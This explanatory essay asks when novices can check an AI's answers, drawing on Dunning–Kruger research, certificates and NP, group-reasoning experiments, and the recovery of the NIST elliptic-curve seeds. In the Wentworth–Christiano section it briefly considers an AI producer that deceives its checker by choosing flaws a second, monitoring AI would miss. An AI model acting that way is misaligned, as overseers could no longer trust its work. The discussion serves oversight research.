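# When checking an AI's answer is easier than producing it, and what novices can check

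## Why would someone who cannot answer a question also be unable to judge an answer?

People now ask AI systems about subjects they have never studied, and then have to decide whether to act on the answer. Sometimes this is easy. Suppose someone who has forgotten their school algebra asks a chatbot for a whole number whose cube, plus twice the number, comes to 1,752. The chatbot answers 12. With a calculator, they can work out that 12 × 12 × 12 is 1,728, add 24, and see that the answer is right, without needing to trust the chatbot or know how to solve a cubic equation.

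Someone about to sign a supply contract might ask an AI whether one of its clauses would get their deposit back if the supplier went bankrupt. The answer is yes, with three paragraphs of reasons that read well. But the reasons would probably also read well if they were wrong, and to find the mistake the person would need to know some insolvency law, which is what they lacked when they asked.

In both cases the person is a *novice*, someone who lacks the knowledge needed to produce a good answer in that domain. A heart surgeon, for example, is a novice at contract law. A *check* is any procedure for accepting or rejecting an answer without producing it from scratch. The novice can check the number 12 but would have to pay a lawyer to check the contract.

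### The double curse

The contract case fits a claim from psychology. Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that people with little skill in a domain suffer a "dual burden" of making mistakes and being unable to recognize them. This is because the skills that make someone competent are "often the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence in that domain". Their standard example is grammar, where a person who doesn't know the rules will write bad sentences and also fail to spot them, whether their own or someone else's.

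In 2003 Dunning and three colleagues restated the idea in *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence*, calling poor performers "doubly cursed". The *double curse* is the claim that recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge as producing one.

The 1999 paper is famous for the Dunning–Kruger effect, which concerns how people rate themselves. Across tests of humour, logic and grammar, Cornell undergraduates in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. A person deciding whether to believe an AI must instead tell a right answer from a wrong one, and two of the paper's experiments are relevant to that ability.

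### Grading other people's answers, and one's own

In Study 3, 84 students took a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with a part underlined, and the student either kept that part as written or picked one of four rewordings. Some weeks later, Kruger and Dunning brought back the bottom quarter (17 students) and the top quarter (19), gave each student five classmates' completed tests, and asked how many questions each classmate had got right.

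The weak students graded less accurately than the strong ones. The grades they gave had an average correlation of .37 with the true scores, compared with .66 for the strong students (a perfect correlation would be 1). Their errors over the five tests totaled 17.4 points, or about 3.5 per test, compared with 9.2 points, or about 1.8 per test, for the strong students.

So weak students made nearly twice the error, but they knew some grammar and could do some grading. They had scored 9.2 out of 20 on their own tests, where guessing would yield about 4. The study is also fairly imprecise. The groups were small, and the graders gave only a total for each test, so someone who marked three bad answers right and three good ones wrong would appear to have graded perfectly. But when the graders looked at their own tests again, the strong students revised their self-ratings in the right direction, while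 the weak students did not lower theirs at all, even though they had just read through better work.

In Study 4, 140 students solved ten versions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, and judged each of their answers. In one version, four cards might show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. To test the rule, you must turn over the A, which could have an even number on its back, and the 4, which could have a vowel. You don't need to turn over the 7, because nothing on its back could break the rule. The bottom quarter of the students got an average of 0.3 puzzles right but thought they had got 5.5.

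A random half of the students then spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to solve such puzzles, while the other half did an unrelated task. Afterwards, all the students marked each of their own test answers as right or wrong. Low scorers who had read the packet accurately judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers, compared with 3.5 for low scorers who had not read it.

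Since nearly all the low scorers' answers were wrong, the 3.5 means that untrained students spotted roughly a third of their wrong answers and accepted the rest. Tossing a coin would get 5, and ignorance alone shouldn't make anyone do worse than that. The likely reason is that the students were judging their own answers. They had picked each one because it looked right, and it still looked right ten minutes later. A novice reading an AI's answer didn't choose that answer, so novices probably judge answers from elsewhere better than the 3.5 suggests.

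The 9.3 also needs some care, because a low scorer who marked every answer as wrong would have scored 9.7. It seems unlikely that the packet only made people more pessimistic, because top scorers who read it raised their estimates of how many puzzles they had solved.

The larger issue is that the packet taught students to solve the puzzles, so they became able to judge answers by becoming able to produce them. Kruger and Dunning themselves point out the paradox that the way to make people recognise their incompetence was to remove it. The experiment shows that knowing how to answer is enough for judging, but not that judging always requires it, because no group was taught to judge answers without also being taught to solve the puzzles.

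### Where the claim stops

Kruger and Dunning expected people who lack a skill to be unable to judge it only in domains where knowing the subject is what makes a person good at it, with grammar and logic as clear examples. Where performance also takes something else, such as physical ability, a person can know the subject well without being able to perform well. Plenty of basketball coaches understand the game thoroughly but cannot dunk, and art appraisers can judge fine calligraphy without having the steady hand to produce it.

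They also mention a golfer who slices the ball onto the bonnet of a parked car and knows at once that the shot was bad. They group this golfer with the coaches, as someone who may understand the game well and still play it badly. For novices, though, it matters more that judging this shot takes almost none of the knowledge a coach relies on, because anyone can see where the ball went. In this respect, the golfer is close to the person with the calculator.

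Another limit they note is that people who know nothing about a subject usually don't overrate themselves in it. Most people readily admit that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. Someone who admits to knowing no Slovenian might ask for help with a translation, but still can't tell whether the translation they get is good.

### What the critics dispute

Critics have attacked the Dunning–Kruger effect for more than twenty years, mostly on statistical grounds, and their main objection is a good one. If everyone makes roughly the same optimistic guess about their score, the worst performers will overestimate themselves and the best will underestimate themselves, even if nobody has more insight than anybody else. The results of Kruger and Dunning's own 20-question logic test (Study 2) fit this pattern. The bottom quarter guessed that they had got 14.2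 right and had really got 9.6, while the top quarter guessed 14.0 and had really got 16.9.

In *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues trace this objection to Krueger and Mueller, who attributed the pattern to regression to the mean combined with a general tendency to feel above average. They also describe a related objection from Burson, Larrick and Klayman that everyone guesses low on tasks that feel hard, so the worst performers look well calibrated and the best look badly underconfident. Ehrlinger's team, which included Dunning and Kruger, replied that poor performers overrated themselves even when they had incentives to be accurate, and that the statistical explanations could not account for the pattern.

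This dispute matters less here because it is about people's guesses of their own total scores. Whether weak performers can tell their right answers from their wrong ones is a separate question, on which a leading group of critics found much the same as the defenders.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the dual-burden account and concluded that they had refuted it. They gave 151 students and graduates 90 pattern puzzles, each with two candidate solutions, and asked them after each puzzle how confident they were. Poor performers were less confident than good ones, and lack of insight did not explain why they overestimated their total scores. But the worse people were at the puzzles, the less their confidence differed between right and wrong answers. Puzzle skill and the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones had a correlation of 0.66.

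In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths reran the grammar and logic tests with about 4,000 people in each. A model in which low scorers are worse at telling whether a given answer is correct fit the data better than one in which everyone is equally good at it.

The newest study, *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026), found similar results when it tested 537 British adults on biology and probability. Those who knew least were unsure of both their right and wrong answers. This suggests that the popular picture of ignorant people as arrogant is mostly wrong. Novices tend to doubt their answers, but their doubts don't help them tell which ones are wrong.

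McIntosh's group considers this part of the finding almost inevitable, and psychologically a bit dull, because a person who lacks the information to know the right answer also lacks the information to know which of their answers are right. But they say this holds only if the task gives no additional feedback. A calculator or a visible golf ball provides such feedback, so the reasoning does not apply in those cases.

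However, in all of these later studies, people judged their own answers. There is less direct evidence on judging someone else's answers, and much of it comes from Study 3.

### What changes when an AI gives the answer

The students in these experiments had to produce answers as well as judge them. An AI takes over the producing, and the novice needs only the judging half. Everything then turns on whether judging takes the same knowledge. If it takes much less, the novice can make good use of expertise they don't have. If it takes the same, they may be worse off in one respect than before: they now hold a confident Slovenian translation, where previously they would have known to leave the proverb alone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on AI use and self-assessment, locates the danger in settings with weak independent feedback, where confidence and real performance most easily drift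 apart. (Some people do recognise a right answer they had missed once they see it, which complicates the picture.)

Describing how well someone judges answers takes two numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers they reject, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right answers they reject. Neither is useful alone. For example, a person who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

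Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A novice can judge its answers only by forming their own opinion on each question and rejecting the AI's answer when the two differ. Suppose also that the novice's opinions are right 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is wrong, the novice disagrees with it whenever they are right, so they reject 60% of the 20 wrong answers, or 12. When the AI is right, the novice disagrees with it whenever they are wrong, so they reject 40% of the 80 right answers, or 32. More generally, on yes-or-no questions, a novice with accuracy *q* who judges answers this way has a catch rate of *q* and a false-alarm rate of 1 − *q*.

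| How the novice decides | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Answers kept | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Goes by their own opinion | 12 | 32 | 56 | 8 (14%) |
| Runs a good check | 18 | 4 | 78 | 2 (3%) |

Rejecting answers by coin toss discards, on average, half of them and leaves the same share of wrong answers among the rest, because it rejects correct and wrong answers at the same rate. Telling novices to be more sceptical may do little better. If they are no more likely to doubt a wrong answer than a correct one, being more sceptical will make them reject more of both.

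A novice who rejects every answer they disagree with is left with a slightly more accurate set, but they throw out 32 right answers to remove 12 wrong ones. If they then act on their own view wherever they disagree, they end up right on 60 questions (the 48 right answers they kept plus the 12 they corrected), when accepting everything would have made them right on 80. These figures also assume that the novice and the AI make mistakes independently, which favors the novice. If the AI goes wrong on hard questions or common misconceptions, the novice will often make the same mistake, and the catch rate drops below 60%.

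A novice in this position does better by trusting the AI blindly than by overruling it, but still cannot tell which 20 answers are wrong. To reach the bottom row of the table, they need a much larger gap between their catch rate and false-alarm rate than their own knowledge can produce. The extra information has to come from an outside source, as it did when the calculator showed 1,728.

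## What makes an answer easier to check than to produce?

The calculator could settle the question about 1,752 because anyone can test whether an answer is right, but the contract question has no such test. Computer scientists have studied this difference for decades, often using questions about whole numbers. Two small examples show much of what matters for a novice.

### Certificates

Suppose a novice asks an AI whether 8,051 has any factors besides 1 and itself. A straightforward way to find out is to divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 22 primes leave a remainder and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times, so this method takes 23 divisions. But if the AI replies "yes, 83 × 97", the novice can confirm it with one multiplication. The check works whether the AI reasoned its way to the factors, guessed them or copied them.

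The pair 83 and 97 is a *certificate*, extra material that comes with an answer and lets someone confirm it by a simple procedure. A certificate saves far more work when the numbers are longer. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Confirming the right pair takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this difference.

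Now suppose the novice asks about 8,053, which is prime. The right answer is that it has no such factors, so the AI has no pair of numbers to show. The novice can check this by dividing 8,053 by each of the 24 primes up to 89. (They can stop there because two factors of 90 or more would multiply to at least 8,100.) But the AI would have needed the same 24 divisions to find the answer this way, so the check saves no work.

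A Pratt certificate is a shorter way to confirm that a large number is prime. For 8,053, it consists of the number 2 and the fact that 8,052 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 11 × 61. The novice raises 2 to the power 8,052, divides by 8,053 and checks that the remainder is 1. Then they divide the exponent 8,052 by each of 2, 3, 11 and 61, which gives 4,026, 2,684, 732 and 132, and find the remainder for each of those powers of 2. None of these remainders may be 1. They are 8,052, 3,497, 2,180 and 6,694, so 8,053 passes. For such a small number, this is more work than the 24 divisions that trial division takes. But for a 100-digit prime, trial division would take more than 10⁴⁷ steps, while a computer can find each remainder in several hundred.

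A novice could follow this recipe to the end without knowing why those remainders show that 8,053 is prime. They have to trust the theorem in number theory that explains it. That is still better than trusting the AI's answer directly, because the theorem is the same for every prime and mathematicians have had a long time to look for errors in it. The AI's answer may be new, and nobody else may ever look at it.

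NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly from scratch. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but not quick to find.

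The definition of NP guarantees a short certificate when the answer is "yes", but not when it is "no". Primality has short certificates for both answers, but for many other questions in NP, nobody knows of one for "no".

### "Here is one" and "there is none"

The same asymmetry also appears outside mathematics. If an AI says that a cheaper flight exists, it can give the flight number, and the user can look up the fare. If it says that no cheaper flight exists, the user would have to search every airline and route to be sure. Similarly, one crash shows that a program has a bug, but no single run can show that it has none. Claims that a medicine has no side effects, or that no other mortgage would suit the borrower better, are hard to check for the same reason.

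Some claims of this kind are easy to check because there are few places to look. Anyone can confirm that a diary has no appointments on Tuesday. The 24 divisions also cover every place where a factor of 8,053 could be. Checking is harder when the list of places is very long, or when the novice doesn't know what belongs on it.

Many ordinary answers contain both kinds of claim. When the AI says that the person can recover the deposit under the supply contract, it is claiming that a certain clause provides for a refund, which the person can check by reading the clause. The answer also assumes that nothing else in the contract or in insolvency law overrides that clause. The AI may never state this assumption, and the person doesn't know where to look for an exception.

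### Which tasks have a cheap check

AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) compares how long tasks take to do and to check. Sudoku and crosswords are far quicker to check than to solve. The same is true of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of AI web research. Finding an answer can mean browsing hundreds of websites, but a checker can search directly for whether a proposed answer fits.

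Other answers take about as long to check as to produce. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, often means adding them again. Some answers take longer to check than to produce. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Similarly, it's easy to suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits people.

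These comparisons set the checker's time against the producer's, which makes less sense when the producer is an AI that writes an essay in seconds, because nearly every check is slow by that standard. A novice will care more about whether checking the answer is quicker than producing one without the AI. Fact-checking an essay on an unfamiliar subject may still be quicker than learning enough to write one.

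Wei also gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though any layperson can quickly verify that it works. This is true of what a visitor can see, such as whether photos load. It is harder to verify that strangers can't read other people's private messages, because that means showing that no way in exists.

Preparation can make checking easier. With the answer key to a maths competition, anyone can mark a final answer. Someone with a good set of tests for a program can check whether it gives the right outputs on those tests without reading the code. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. In Wei's example, a list of famous Dutch footballers would help mark answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but someone would still have to look up the less famous names.

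An answer key or a set of tests, prepared in advance by someone who knows what a right answer looks like, lets a novice check an answer without having that knowledge. An answer key isn't much help to someone with a question of their own, since if they had the key they wouldn't need the AI. Tests are more useful, because a person can often state what a program should do in a few cases without being able to write the program.

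Wei is mainly interested in training AI systems. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training works by producing many attempts and scoring them. If so, AI should be most reliable on tasks that are easy to check, and the questions a novice can't check will tend to be ones where the AI has had less practice against a clear standard. There are exceptions, because developers can train AI on questions whose answer keys the user never sees.

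### Is checking easier in general?

The slogan "verification is easier than generation" is popular in AI safety, where several plans depend on people supervising AI systems that do work the supervisors couldn't do themselves. John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), argues that the intuition behind it comes from a biased sample. People who think about P and NP get used to checking being easy, but NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they have learned only that checking is easier than solving for problems of that kind.

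His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops, so in this case producing an example is easier than checking someone else's.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that most people get the intuition that checking is easier from everyday life. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and recognizing that software is useful is easier than writing it. He added that nobody has to accept an answer that is hard to check. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring that one. Similarly, he would reject a program if it was unclear whether it would stop, and ask for one that obviously does.

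*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares methods that discover facts about a program, such as the range of values a variable can take, with methods that check a stated fact. It proves that any discovery method can be turned into an equally powerful checking method, provided the checker may answer "don't know". When there are infinitely many possible facts, the reverse conversion is impossible in general, so discovery is strictly harder.

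A commenter on Wentworth's post explains that, in the formal sense, checking can never be harder than solving, because a checker can always ignore the certificate and solve the problem again. Novices can't do that, because they couldn't solve the problem in the first place.

Wentworth replied to Christiano that sending back unclear cases works less well against a producer who is looking for something that will fool the checker, because that producer will deliver work that looks fine. He added that everyday experience is a biased sample, since people mostly outsource work that is easy to check. He argued that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that if missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers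 either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to delegate work.

They came closest to agreeing on software security. Christiano accepts that confirming that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because the defender has to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker may have hidden in one place. But a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, and other AI systems could do that. The alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real once a second model points it out.

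Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce a flaw that stays hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth said that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common. He offered juries as indirect evidence, saying jurors often can't tell which lawyer's argument is wrong. Another commenter objected that juries might also go wrong by misunderstanding or ignoring the legal criteria. Christiano answered that anyone can look for flaws that take an hour or ten hours to confirm, and that someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. He had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once told where they were, though he hadn't tested this.

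A third participant made what seems to be the best objection to this. Confirming that one problem exists is easy, but the user wants to know that there are none. If the AI keeps pointing out flaws and the user keeps fixing them, the user never gains a reason to believe the work is right.

A search that finds no flaw doesn't prove an answer is correct, but it is still evidence, and its strength depends on how good the searcher is at finding flaws. Take the 100 answers from before, of which 20 were wrong. If a second AI points out a real flaw in 18 of the wrong ones and the novice confirms each flaw, 82 answers remain and only 2 of them (2%) are wrong. If the second AI finds flaws in just 6, 94 answers remain and 14 of them (15%) are wrong. In both cases, all the novice sees about any remaining answer is that nobody found a flaw in it. To judge how strong that evidence is, they need to know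 what share of wrong answers the second AI catches, and a producer who is trying to deceive them will choose flaws the second AI misses.

Wentworth is right that no general law makes checking an answer easier than producing it, and his point about biased samples is a good reason to distrust lists of examples, including Wei's. Christiano is right that delegation can work without such a law, but it does need a way to refuse unclear work and a supplier who can do better when asked.

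However, Christiano's two remedies are harder for a novice to use than for a programmer. Someone who knows no law would find both the right and the wrong answer about the contract unclear, so if they sent back every answer that wasn't obviously right, they would reject both. And if a second AI objects that a section of the insolvency code overrides the refund clause, the novice still has to judge whether it does. Novices can easily confirm a flaw only when it can be demonstrated, as when a program crashes or a sum comes out wrong.

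Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that buyers miss flaws in products because they don't know what to look for, which leaves manufacturers little reason to fix them. He says that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed and that would have been worth paying to fix. He expects the same problem when people delegate research to AI, and thinks that "the delegator's incompetence" will be a major bottleneck.

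That seems too gloomy about household goods. One person replied that buyers have limited time and benefit greatly from things they couldn't have made, even if a long investigation would turn up improvements. A refrigerator that keeps food cold is worth having even if it has hidden faults. But Wentworth's worry still applies when only some important properties are hard to check. When the discussion turned to AI risk, he argued that a single property is enough to block delegation if it is both hard to check and necessary for survival. The same is true when the stakes are smaller. A person can check that an AI's meal plan is cheap, varied and easy to cook, but if they have kidney disease and can't tell whether it contains too much potassium, those checks don't show that the plan is safe for them.

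### Effort and knowledge

Wentworth also uses the refrigerator to argue that most real problems lie outside NP. He doesn't know how to write a test that only the best refrigerator for him would pass. A commenter replied that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem, so the theory of NP doesn't apply to it. Both noticed that a faster computer wouldn't help, because we don't know what to test.

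Much of the debate treats the effort that a check takes and the knowledge that it takes as the same thing. They can come apart in both directions:

| | Takes little knowledge of the subject | Takes much knowledge of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Takes little effort | Multiplying 83 by 97 | Judging a diagnosis in seconds, as an experienced doctor can |
| Takes much effort | Adding two 900-digit numbers again by hand | Reviewing a long research paper |

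The double curse is a claim about knowledge, so only the left-hand column of the table weakens it. Wei measures ease of checking by time, and by that measure the doctor's check is one of the easiest in the table, but it is no use to a patient. A novice could re-add the 900-digit numbers as well as a mathematician could, though it would take a tedious hour or so.

Effort is also much easier to remove than a lack of knowledge. A computer adds 900-digit numbers instantly, so a novice who has one can move that task to the top of the table. But a computer can't make up for missing knowledge until someone who has that knowledge turns it into a procedure, as number theorists did for primes.

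Carrying out a procedure can take much less knowledge than understanding why it works. A novice can calculate the five remainders for 8,053 without knowing what they mean. But they need a reason to believe the procedure is right, and that reason shouldn't come only from the AI whose answer they are checking. An AI that is wrong about the answer could also be wrong about how to check it, and the novice might then carefully run a useless test.

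### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

A discovery from October 2026 shows how much someone without expert knowledge can learn from this kind of check. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which are equations used in digital signatures and secure web connections. Each curve came with a seed, an arbitrary-looking number that a scrambling function turned into part of the equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found one that gave a curve it secretly knew how to break. They had some basis for this suspicion, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, because the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, a random number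 generator.

Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves, remembered making them from a humorous English sentence but had forgotten the wording. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the original sentence. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) includes a prediction that finding it would badly damage the backdoor theory "even for people totally unfamiliar with basic curve math".

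Solinas had misremembered. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's AI, Claude, without mentioning the sentence, and that Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes. The search took expertise. According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), Claude noticed that in some seeds every 32-bit block began with a zero, a pattern that had a 1 in 5,810 chance of happening by accident but that one common random-number generator would produce. Claude then used an advanced algebraic method to recover the generator's starting values, which were clock readings.

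Checking the answer is much simpler than finding it. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the full procedure, which is to start the drand48 generator with the time in seconds and take its output 20 bytes at a time. When the starting time is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd batch is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Valsorda wrote his own program to confirm this and paid out the bounty.

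Anyone who can run a short program can do the same, and they can compare two 40-character strings without knowing any cryptography. A match by luck is practically impossible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even 10,000 batches for each second would give fewer than 10¹² candidates, while there are more than 10⁴⁸ possible seeds.

So a novice can confirm where the seeds came from, which is a "here is one" claim with the clock reading as its certificate. But the suspicious public wanted to know that there was no backdoor, and the clock reading alone doesn't show this, because the NSA could have tried many clock readings. Also, only about half of the usable seeds from this procedure ever appeared in a published standard, and nobody knows why the others did not. For P-256, the 876th batch would have worked too.

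Valsorda deals with this by counting the choices the NSA could have had. Any second in 1997 or 1998, combined with any of the first 16 usable candidates, gives about a billion possible seeds, or 30 bits of freedom. The technique that two cryptographers, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, had described for planting a weakness relied on 70 bits, which is about a trillion times as many possibilities. A novice can follow this arithmetic but has to rely on experts to judge whether some cleverer technique would have needed only a billion tries. Valsorda is confident that none exists, and most practitioners had trusted the curves all along, partly because 25 years of expert attacks had found no such weakness.

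## Can someone who got a question wrong recognise the right answer when shown it?

A novice can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051 without reading any explanation. More often, an AI's answer comes with an argument that the novice has to judge. Research on groups suggests that people can sometimes do this well. Only 10% to 20% of people working alone solve the standard version of the Wason card puzzle, which Kruger and Dunning used in their Study 4. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) describes an experiment by Moshman and Geil in which 70% to 80% of people could solve it when they discussed it in small groups. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". If one member has understood the problem, the group adopts that member's answer, even if everyone else started out wrong.

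### When truth wins

A *demonstrable answer* is one that a person who has found it can show to be correct to people who haven't. In 1986 the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for this, which Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, summarise:

1. The group agrees on a system for solving the problem, such as algebra.
2. There is enough information to work out the answer within that system.
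3. Someone in the group knows the answer and has the ability and motivation (and, in the original wording, the time) to demonstrate it.
4. The others know enough to recognise a right answer when they see one.

The fourth condition describes people who know too little to find the answer but enough to recognise it. If the double curse held, there would be no such people. Laughlin and Ellis were stating what a demonstration requires, so their list doesn't show how common these people are.

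Laughlin placed group tasks on a scale from "intellective" tasks, such as algebra problems, which have a provable answer, to "judgmental" tasks, such as jury decisions, where the group can only try to agree. In algebra, one member with the right answer is usually enough for the group to get it right. Vocabulary and general-knowledge questions tend to take two, presumably because someone who knows what a word means can't prove it and needs a second person to back them up. In juries, where nobody can prove which verdict is correct even though one may well be, the larger faction usually wins.

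Levine and Smith add that demonstrability depends on the people as well as the task. One insolvency lawyer might be able to demonstrate to another that the deposit in the supply contract is safe, but not to the client.

### The bat and the ball

Trouche and colleagues tested whether people adopt right answers because of the arguments for them or because the person giving the answer sounds sure. In Experiment 1, 42 students in Paris solved three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The best known asks for the price of a ball that is $1.00 cheaper than a bat, when the two together come to $1.10. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

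After answering each puzzle, the students read an earlier participant's argument and could then change their answer. The arguments were on paper, so students couldn't be swayed by tone of voice, and none contained phrases like "it's obvious". Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched to it in 18 of 40 cases (45%). Students who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one switched in none of 35 cases.

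In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the two prices must add up to $1.10 and differ by $1.00. If the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, both conditions hold. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat $1.00, the total is right but the difference is only 90 cents. One of the arguments for 5 cents consisted of little more than this check. An argument for 10 cents was that the bat costs $1 and the ball costs the rest, which gives the right total but leaves the difference unchecked.

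Finding the answer usually takes some algebra. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, so 2*x* + 1 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. Someone who couldn't set up that equation can still check the answer with one addition and one subtraction.

Even so, students who had answered incorrectly rejected the right answer in 55% of cases. That is a high rate for a check that takes seconds, and presumably many of them never did the subtraction.

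The 0 out of 35 result is less relevant to novices than it looks, because those students had already solved the puzzle. Someone using an AI needs to reject bad arguments without having found the answer first. Another of the team's experiments comes closer to testing this. In its puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, although most people say there is no way to tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched after reading an argument for the right one, and all but three of those 65 could then justify it properly.

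The team then changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The correct answer is now that there is no way to tell, and the old argument for "yes" no longer works, though it mentions all the same people. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind after reading it. With the original question, presented in the same way, 21 of 50 people who had answered incorrectly changed their mind. The 26 were probably no better at logic than the 50, since the correct answer to the new question is also the one that first comes to mind. This suggests that people who can't solve such a puzzle can still tell a good argument from a bad one. But the bad argument had been written for the original question, whereas an AI can write a convincing argument for a wrong answer to whatever question it is asked.

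### Confidence and discussion

Confidence made little difference to who changed their mind. Among the 166, the more confident half switched slightly more often than the less confident half (42% against 36%), a gap that could easily be chance.

In Experiment 3, 98 Swiss students tried the original Linda puzzle, first on their own and then in groups of three to five. Among those in the analysis, 22% got it right alone and 63% after discussion. In 11 groups at least one member had started with the right answer, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of them a single member convinced everyone else, and in four the most confident member had started out wrong.

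Trouche and colleagues left out one group that rejected the right answer even though a member had found it. Its members followed the logic but objected that widowed people, or people in civil unions, may be neither clearly "married" nor "not married". This group failed the first condition on Laughlin and Ellis's list because it didn't accept the assumption on which the puzzle's answer depends.

Confidence mattered more in some earlier experiments. Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs easy maths problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, note that few studies had observed group discussions directly, so it was unclear how often members who are right show the others why. In their experiment, people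 who alone had the right answer but felt unsure of it tended not to speak up. Trouche and colleagues reply that on multiple-choice questions some people are right by luck and can't show why their answer is right. In their group experiments, they counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it.

There was a more interesting exception in their Experiment 4, with 151 French ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups where someone had started with it. On a third problem, it prevailed in only 8 of 13. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. How much does he make? If he starts with €100, he then has €40, €110, €30 and €120, so he makes €20. The tempting answer is €10, because buying back for €80 what he had sold for €70 feels like losing €10. The team suggested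 that children with the right answer could add up the transactions but couldn't explain what was wrong with the other way of thinking. Johnson and Torcivia had found the same with pairs of adults. So people may not accept a correct calculation if the wrong answer still looks right to them.

*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (2024) found that groups were better than individuals at judging whether a conclusion follows from two factual premises, but here too their advantage was much smaller than on the card puzzle.

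### What the solvers already knew

These results contradict the double curse less directly than they seem to, because everyone who got the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong could add and subtract. They lacked one idea, which they learned from the argument.

After the group discussions in Experiment 3, each student worked alone on two new puzzles of the same kind. The answer to one was "yes" and to the other "cannot be determined", so repeating the earlier answer couldn't solve both. Of the 55 students whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both. These 31 seem to have learned to recognise the right answer and to produce it together, as did the students who read Kruger and Dunning's training packet. The other 24 may have recognised the right answer without learning to find one, or they may have gone along with their group, and the experiment doesn't show which.

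Discussion helps much less when people lack the necessary concepts, not just the insight that solves the problem. Levin and Druyan gave 13-year-olds a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, which they had probably never been taught. The students did worse after discussing it. Trouche and colleagues point out that people without the right concepts can have sensible arguments for the wrong answer. The deposit question is more like this problem than the bat-and-ball problem, because a client who doesn't know how bankruptcy affects a contract can't make up for that with one good hint.

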